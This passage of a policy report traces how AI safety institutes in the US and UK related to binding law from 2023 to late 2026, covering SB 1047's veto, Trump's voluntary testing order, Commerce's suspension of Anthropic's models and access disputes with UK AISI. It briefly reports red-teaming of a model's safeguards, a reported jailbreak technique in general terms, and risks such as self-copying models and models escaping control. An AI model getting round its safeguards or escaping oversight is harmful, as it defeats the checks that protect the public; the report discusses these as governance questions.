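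The order also dealt with the lack of an agreed way to test such models. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies would then report results based on that guidance. Until then, they had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and models that copy themselves. The reporting duty was due six months before the guidance. Biden's officials did not think they had to settle how to test models before imposing a legal duty.

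In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The Defense Production Act allows up to a year in prison for wilful violations, but its maximum fine of $10,000 is small for companies of this size.

The order supplied only disclosure, one of the four powers that an institute lacks without a law. It did not require developers to allow testing of their models, fix faults or delay releases. Peter Salib, a law professor, went further in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), writing that the order "contained no substantive safety mandates" and merely directed agencies to study the problem with the companies. He was right about safety mandates, but his summary leaves out the reporting duty, which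 the companies could not legally refuse.

### A California bill built on federal standards

The best American test of the charge that safety institutes took the place of binding law came in California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. The same day, NIST launched a consortium of outside organisations to support US AISI. The bill would carry the consortium's work forward and help "codify those best practices in statute", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. His office argued against relying on Washington because Congress was paralysed and the future of Biden's order was in doubt.

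SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which Wiener's office estimated would cost more than $100 million to reach. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had to set up safety procedures before training a model, assess its risks before using or releasing it, and have outside auditors check their work. The state attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that in August Wiener dropped a planned new state agency and limited lawsuits to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic suggested many of these changes.

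That summer, federal lawmakers and companies wrote to California's leaders about the bill. Their letters show whether any of them cited the unfinished work of NIST or US AISI as a reason to wait.

### "Which does not yet exist"

Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill required firms to follow guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She urged the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They also said that NIST had not yet issued the guidance, according to a news report reproduced by iSideWith.

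Supporters of the bill replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance, and that NIST had published detailed recommendations in July. Those recommendations were still a draft, so Lofgren had a point about timing. But her own letter called the guidance voluntary, so its absence seems unlikely to have stopped a developer from complying with the bill. Wiener had linked his bill to federal standards so that it could change with the science, but this let critics object that the standards were not ready.

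After the August amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly that there was still no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Both had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, but they also argued that on this subject the state should defer to Congress, which they described as formulating "a regulatory scheme for AI".

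Neither letter named US AISI. Lofgren would probably have made the same scientific objection if the institute had never existed, because the standards would then have been even further off. But NIST's work gave her a reason to expect the standards soon, which made delay look temporary.

### How companies used the institute

Trade associations were more direct. The Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association asked Newsom to veto the bill on 30 August, the day after NIST announced US AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. SIIA and CTA (2024) wrote that leading firms were working closely with the institute, and that this was "a sensible way to advance frontier model safety" while the science of measurement was at an early stage. They also argued that developers could not comply with the bill because no standards existed for measuring the risks. The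 associations thus used both the institute's progress and the gaps in its work as arguments against the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of business groups, objected that SB 1047 would hold developers liable for what others did with their models. The chamber said it would "even support" a similar effort in California the next year, perhaps building on the standards US AISI had just released. This offer committed the chamber to nothing and came in a letter asking for a veto, though it sounds like sequencing, with standards first and law later. The national U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts, but did not mention US AISI.

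OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that national security was the federal government's responsibility. It listed US AISI among the bodies best placed to manage the risks, and warned that states competing for scarce experts would dilute those bodies' expertise. It also cited its support for a Senate bill to give the institute "Congressional backing". OpenAI was therefore opposing a binding state law while asking for a firmer legal basis for a federal institute that could not compel it to do anything.

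Anthropic agreed with part of this argument but drew a different conclusion. In July, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it to keep the state from enforcing detailed standards before any harm occurred. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy, the first in the industry and less than a year old, when it applied the policy to a product launch. A legislature writing such rules would probably get some of them wrong. Anthropic proposed that companies write and publish their own safety plans, and that courts consider the quality of a plan after a catastrophe.

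After Wiener accepted many of its amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It doubted that Congress would act in time. It described a sequence in which US AISI would probably develop non-binding guidance first, "which California can then utilize in its own regulations".

Anthropic and OpenAI sent these letters on the same day and signed similar testing agreements the same month, so working with US AISI evidently did not determine a company's view of a binding law. OpenAI may have wanted its agreement partly to show that a law was unnecessary, but the letters cannot prove this. It also objected for other reasons, including a fear that companies would leave California.

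### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using a model in a risky setting. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not, but said its approach had to rest on evidence and science. As examples, he cited US AISI, which was "developing guidance on national security risks", and the risk analyses his own agencies were conducting.

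Newsom's explanation of his veto is stronger evidence than anything in the British record, because he publicly cited the institute when explaining why he had blocked a binding law. It is still not conclusive, since he mentioned US AISI in only one sentence near the end and called it one of many efforts under way. A governor who had already decided on a veto, for whatever reason, would have wanted to show that somebody was working on the problem. His objection to the threshold would stand without that sentence, and an objection to a threshold is normally a reason to amend a bill rather than veto it.

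Newsom feared that the law would give people a false sense of security, but critics of the veto could also say that he gave them one himself by citing an institute with fewer powers than the law would have created.

Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day, saying that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Congress and the Administration had both stopped moving on AI governance within four months.

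### The federal alternative disappears

The bill that OpenAI endorsed, S. 4178, would have written US AISI into law. The Senate commerce committee approved it in the summer of 2024, and the House science committee approved a similar bill in September. Neither reached a vote of the full chamber before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so both lapsed. This left the institute without a basis in statute, but the country lost no binding rule, since testing would have stayed voluntary.

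The binding rule ended seventeen days later, on 20 January, when Trump's Order 14148 rescinded Biden's order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The reporting duty depended on Biden's instruction to the Commerce Secretary, and the permanent rule was unfinished, so rescinding the order removed the basis for the duty. US AISI was easier to leave in place because it was part of NIST, an established agency, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary.

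A finished regulation or an act of Congress would have taken longer to undo. The Biden administration had spent more than a year building a testing body and negotiating access while the reporting rule remained a proposal. There is no sign that work on the institute held up the rule, which a different part of the Commerce Department was writing. Officials may have expected to have more time.

By the summer the institute was smaller and its future was uncertain. NIST had lost many employees since February, according to *AI governance at a crossroads*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by the economist Sebastien Laye.

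### From safety to standards and innovation

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that censorship and regulations had for too long been justified in the name of national security, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never issued a regulation and had no power to impose the limits he said were ending.

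The new body, CAISI, stayed within NIST and kept its voluntary agreements. It was to focus on what Lutnick's department called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and its name and tasks no longer included the broader idea of AI safety. It became the industry's main government contact for testing and also took on assessing the AI systems of foreign rivals, including searching them for hidden weaknesses. Laye, who thought the old institute favored regulation too much, approved of the change, which he summed up as "Fewer safety worries and regulations, more innovation and opportunities."

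Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, part of a budget bill that Trump supported. Gross (2025) reported in *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation* that members of both parties had praised NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks at hearings. Thomas Leithauser, a legal analyst, told her that "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations." Patrice Williams-Lindo, a consultant she also interviewed, called NIST "the soft law before the hard law hits". Leithauser's remark suggests that a body that does not regulate suits legislators who do not want rules, while Williams-Lindo expected NIST's guidance to prepare the way for rules. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, thought voluntary guidance inadequate and asked why Congress wanted to "take the cops off the beat". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so federal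 standards had not persuaded senators to block state laws.

Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for more evaluation and fewer rules. It told agencies to remove regulations that hindered AI and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. It also called for CAISI to work with developers on evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and suggested that regulators could eventually use evaluations when applying existing law.

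An administration that wanted to end all oversight would probably not have given CAISI that work. The plan opposed rules on the grounds that they would slow American companies in the race with China, and it presented testing as useful for national security and for helping businesses trust AI. It did not argue that CAISI's testing made rules unnecessary. The administration had already revoked the reporting duty, months before it decided what to do with the institute. Its view of regulation explains both decisions better than the idea that one led to the other.

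### Answers from Washington and Sacramento

The five questions give different answers for the federal government and for California.

Federal officials did not cite the institute as a reason for having no law. Trump's administration objected to regulation itself, as Vance had made plain in Paris. Congress did not drop a planned frontier law when US AISI appeared, either. OpenAI's letter mentioned "a series of bills to regulate frontier models" in Congress, but the example it gave was the bill to authorise the institute. In California, Wiener introduced SB 1047 three months after the institute was created and intended to build on its work, so the institute's creation cannot have displaced his bill. Trade groups did later use US AISI to argue for a veto, and Newsom also cited it.

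Rival explanations are strong in both places. In Washington, the change of president is enough to explain the loss of the reporting duty. In California, the opponents' letters dealt mostly with liability, open-source models, shutdown requirements and the local economy, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Without the references to NIST and US AISI, the letters would still have most of their objections and most of their signatories. Only the claim that federal bodies were already dealing with the problem would be badly weakened.

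US AISI contributed something to lawmaking. Biden's order relied on NIST's guidance for its reports, and Wiener's bill drew on the same standards. But the order still required companies to report while the guidance was missing, whereas Lofgren treated the missing guidance as a reason to set the whole bill aside.

Supporters kept pressing for a law after the veto. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, called the decision "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, and said the campaign was just getting started. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote to the members of Congress who had asked for the veto and urged them to pass the parts of the bill they had said they liked. Lofgren and Eshoo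 had praised the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting, but Congress enacted neither for AI developers in 2024 or 2025.

Salib argued in June 2025 that people who wanted a better law had repeatedly helped defeat a reasonable one. He thought rejecting a state bill made sense only if its critics could describe a better law and had reason to believe Congress would pass it. The federal lawmakers of 2024 could at least point to an executive order in force, an institute at work and bills in committee. They did not allow for the chance that an election three months away would end most of this, though Wiener's office had raised doubts in February about the order's future.

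In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier developers. If the institute contributed to the veto, it helped delay California's law by a year and weaken it, though the industry's objections played a much larger part.

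## The United States in 2026: voluntary testing by order, compulsory testing by bill

After Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty in January 2025, the federal government had a testing body but no rule written for frontier developers. His administration took more interest in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, credited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber with "effectively reshaping" the administration's AI policy. The administration then took two steps, neither based on a law about AI. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their models for testing. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the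 company switched them off for everyone.

### An invitation to be tested

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up classified benchmarks and a framework for working with developers. The benchmarks would measure a model's cyber capabilities, and a model above a set threshold would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

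Developers can decline to take part in any of this. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The order therefore grants none of the four powers that an institute lacks without a law. The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the developer gives its partners the model, which may be well before the public gets it. Testers could see a model quite early, but a developer that gave them only two days would still be taking part.

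Trump's order sets its threshold by what a model can do, whereas Biden's used computing power, which a company could calculate. The change addresses Newsom's objection to the California bill's focus on the most expensive models. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and testing requires the developer's consent. If the developer doesn't take part, the NSA can't examine the model before release and so can't designate it in time. The Congressional Research Service also noted that officials may make the criteria too narrow and that the review may be too short to reveal the risks.

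The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at breaking into networks but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI's tasks included biological and chemical weapons.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security were to lead the work, and they had to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The order also puts the NSA, which has its own uses for the models, in charge of designating them. Three days later, Trump told the national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI is part of a measurement agency, so it did not have the conflicts that the NSA may face: an agency that wants to use a model has a reason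 to stay on good terms with its developer, and an intelligence service will not always want to publicise the flaws it finds.

### Ninety days, cut to thirty

According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the earlier draft asked developers for 90 days of access. The Mondaq article calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change and describes it as a compromise between a faction that feared what advanced models could do to national security and one that feared safety reviews would stifle innovation.

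The same lawyers describe months of debate and several abrupt reversals. They thought the administration had stopped short of compulsory approval while hoping for "a similar result through voluntary participation". Section 3(c) looks like a concession to opponents of regulation, since a voluntary framework hardly needs a clause to establish that it is not compulsory.

In these accounts, nobody argued for a shorter review on the grounds that CAISI was already testing models. Trump's own explanation, in the order's opening lines, was that America led in AI partly because it refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Without CAISI, the same two factions would probably have reached much the same compromise. BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point", which sounds as if further steps would follow, but the order named none and set no date for reviewing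 the framework.

### Terms that outsiders could not read

A White House official confirmed that the administration had met the 1 August deadline but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House was due to brief companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details by that morning, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The Croatian site tportal wrote in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing a report by Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both accounts may be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text.

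The official told Axios that unclassified information would not necessarily become public. The criteria for covered models and the assessment methods would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still published nothing by 10 September.

There is good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because published tests could show attackers what to look for and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. UK AISI also keeps its methods confidential. The case for hiding the other terms is weaker, because outsiders cannot criticise a company for breaking terms they have never seen. Semafor pointed out that companies the White House had not briefed would find it hard to decide whether to join. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider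 whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release, but lawmakers cannot judge the voluntary approach well without knowing what developers agreed to.

On 29 September AI executives signed the voluntary White House accord on internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight. As press reports described the accord, a company could meet all three commitments without giving any government tester access to a model.

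In October CNA reported that officials from the testing agency, by then called CAISSI, were to move to the White House. The agency had played only a minor part in the June decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the move could bring its experts closer to the people who make such decisions. It would also make them less independent. NIST has a long-standing reputation for measurement, while a president can reorganise his own staff at will, and findings from the White House will look like policy. Kyle, by contrast, had wanted to put UK AISI beyond the reach of any minister.

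### Nearly three weeks offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It is for the general public and uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Reuters, 2026). In the weeks before the launch, the American government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly disables the safeguards.

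A researcher at Amazon then reported a way round the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on to officials, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide.

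Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not say what had made the risk urgent. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that Lutnick's standard would halt new releases by every frontier company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody in government had raised it.

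Talks on Monday 15 June failed. CAISI took part, according to *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* in The Deep Dive, a minor outlet. Commerce offered to restore Fable if Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, but Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos again. By then Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not explain what that meant.

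Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Thomas and colleagues reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models and address them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. A company source said Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the technique, and that developers had already patched the flaws it had found.

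### An export rule used as an off switch

Lutnick's letter is an "is informed" notice, with which Commerce tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

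The regulation fits Lutnick's action poorly. It concerns a short list of countries, yet he applied it to every foreigner everywhere, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented. It is also unclear whether using a model amounts to exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

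The government's best answer concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the replies to train a rival. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. If a model's abilities can be extracted this way, giving foreigners access to it may amount to giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of slow, difficult extraction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

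Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. A company facing criminal penalties can't easily wait for a judge to rule on whether controls are lawful, and Anthropic had complied within hours. Fable 5 stayed offline for the rest of June.

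The letter gave Washington much of what a frontier AI law might have. It blocked two models. It also led Anthropic to build a safeguard the company had thought unnecessary, which comes close to ordering a fix. The final settlement included promises to report malicious activity and to agree on protocols for later releases. Section 3(c) of Trump's order did not bar the letter, because it limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers.

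However, the power is narrower than it looks. Lutnick could reach American users only because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreigners. A developer that checked nationality could have kept serving Americans, and the provisions he cited would be hard to apply to a danger that had nothing to do with foreigners, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The public also had no criteria for judging the decision. Hoefer warned that when officials make policy through single enforcement actions, the precedents can add up to rules that nobody has debated. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) told Lutnick that he appeared to have made a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry.

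The suspension also increased the pressure on developers to take part in voluntary testing. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this, and described it as a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. Before the suspension, Mondaq's lawyers had predicted that joining the framework might prove close to compulsory in practice, given the risk of national security scrutiny. Sharing a model early delays a developer by at most a few weeks, while a developer that refuses now knows that the government can cut off existing customers' access to its products with a letter on a Friday afternoon.

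CAISI had little to do with the export controls. Despite months of testing agreements, Lutnick did not consult the testers before he acted, and nothing required him to. When he lifted the controls, he credited an evaluation by his department's export bureau, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In June 2026, ministerial discretion served in place of a binding law, and the government would have had that discretion without a testing body.

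### What the bills would let a tester do

Congress could replace this discretion with a statute. Anthropic asked for one on the day it shut down its models, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That month OpenAI asked for compulsory testing by CAISI. This was a large change from 2024, when it opposed California's bill and asked Congress only to give the institute firmer backing. But by June 2026 developers may have preferred a test with fixed rules to an unpredictable veto, and a federal duty would also bind their competitors.

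The bills in Congress differ greatly in what they would let a tester do. The bill that the House science committee advanced in June would write CAISI into law and fund it but give it none of the four powers. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. As its title indicates, that act addresses discrimination, not the weapons and hacking risks that CAISI studies.

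The toughest proposal was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over material on request, including code and model weights. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would block a release only if the developer refused to take part, so a company could in principle cooperate fully, get alarming results and launch anyway. The senators chose a department with experience of secret and dangerous technology over CAISI, the institute that was already testing AI models. If the bill passed, CAISI's expertise would be useful to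 the new programme only if its staff moved there or shared what they knew.

A bipartisan discussion draft, a text that members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill, appeared in the same week as Trump's order. The law firm Pillsbury says it would set up a federal framework for governing AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. It is probably the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Congressional Research Service describes as covering transparency, risk assessment and security testing of frontier models.

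### Testing in exchange for state law

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Opponents of AI regulation mainly want this from Congress, because California and New York already bind frontier developers and other states may follow. In December 2025 Trump called for a national framework that would preempt state AI laws that "stifle innovation", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot abolish state laws by order, so Trump also told agencies to look for ways to limit them. Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

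A bill that combines federal testing with preemption could replace binding law with voluntary testing, which is what critics accuse the institutes of doing. Suppose Congress wrote CAISI into law with no new powers and in the same act suspended state laws on frontier models. Developers would lose duties they already have and testing would remain voluntary, but supporters could still describe the act as strengthening oversight. Suspending state laws for only a few years would limit the damage only if Congress passed something better in the meantime, and it has never passed a law on frontier models.

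The exchange could also be a good one. Few states could match a federal testing body with access to classified information, and a federal duty to submit to testing might protect people better than differing state disclosure rules. Whether it does depends on how much power the testing body gets and how much state law Congress removes in return. States may go further if federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling. For example, if a federal act gave developers 15 days to report an accident, a floor would let a state require a report within three days, while a ceiling would keep the limit at 15 days everywhere.

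In November the Democrat Lori Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her new version would also expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. These additions use the power to require disclosure, as Biden's order did, although audits would let someone other than the developer check its statements. Obernolte, who also sponsored the bill to write CAISI into law, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

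### A year without a federal law

The 2026 record gives little support to the claim that testing replaced a federal law. The administration said it objected to burdensome regulation, and it did not cite CAISI's work as a reason to do without a statute. The closest thing to a dropped plan was the 90-day review, which Trump abandoned after an adviser objected. Opposition to regulation and the dispute over state laws are enough to explain why Congress passed nothing.

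CAISI did little to prepare a law either. Several bills would use or authorise federal testing, and the committee vote in June shows that members of both parties valued the agency. But the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments that month, so lawmakers could not cite new results from it in support of a bill. The halt in publication is also a reason to doubt that the agency reassured anybody. Voters told exit pollsters in November that they were worried about AI and data centres, and the two leading developers had both asked for binding federal rules.

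Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, as Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December. The FRONTIER Act and every other unfinished bill will lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. Opponents in the Senate can delay most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans there. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans to reach 290 votes in the House and 11 to reach 67 in the Senate.

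Democrats also disagree about procedure. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept the party leadership in a contest with Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers.

If Democrats can't override a veto, they will have to offer Trump something, and he has already asked for preemption. Trahan's floor may therefore be an opening position. Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. If those states pass their own AI laws, developers will want preemption more, and Democrats in Congress will be able to demand a stronger federal tester in return for it.

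## What voluntary access has delivered

The lack of a binding law matters less if companies voluntarily do what the law would have required. The institutes' record since 2023 shows how far voluntary cooperation has replaced legal powers to compel access, require disclosure, order fixes and block releases. Most of the evidence is British because UK AISI is the larger tester and MPs spent the autumn of 2026 questioning it and the developers.

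### Access given

Sunak secured the first promise of access in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic visited Downing Street. They agreed to let a government team test their newest models before release, according to a January 2025 article on the Russian site PulseHub. The promise was not binding, and by the spring of 2024 journalists were reporting that three of the four main developers had not given the institute the early access it wanted.

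Access improved over the next two years. PulseHub counted 16 models that UK AISI had tested by the start of 2025, several of them before release. By May 2026 CAISI's agreements also covered Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. According to Westminster Brief, a British minister told the Lords in June that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. In late August the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

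No statute required any of this, so anyone who judged voluntary testing by the 2024 reports would have underestimated it. The improvement lasted until September 2026.

### Access refused and regained

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The model had relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to approved partners.

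In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had the model. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra and said the institute's relationships let it examine "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

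The testing De Zoete described covered only some models. By testing one leading model, a government can learn roughly what others will soon be able to do, since rival developers tend to reach similar capabilities within months. But it cannot find faults specific to a model it doesn't test, which is a particular concern when that model has relaxed safeguards.

Later in September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mint traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. An unnamed American official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems first,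 and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier, which is consistent with that policy if American testers had finished with Astra before UK AISI tested it.

It is less clear that the request explains the refusal of access to Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, while Bloomberg reported that the company had given no explanation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but de Zoete's letter concerned only Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the administration had "blocked" testers outside the United States, whereas the other reports describe a request.

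On 12 October the British government announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the American government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Narayan said that officials had spent weeks trying "to retain access", including at the United Nations and at a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House request was reportedly about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the announcement does not establish that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

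Voluntary testing of an American model thus needs the consent of the developer and, at times, of the White House. A British law could bind only the developer, and only if the developer wanted British customers. But a legal duty like the EU's, which lets officials demand access, would have given Anthropic a legal reason to grant it against the White House's wishes. Without such a duty, Britain had to negotiate while it also wanted other things from Washington.

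### Who decides what becomes public

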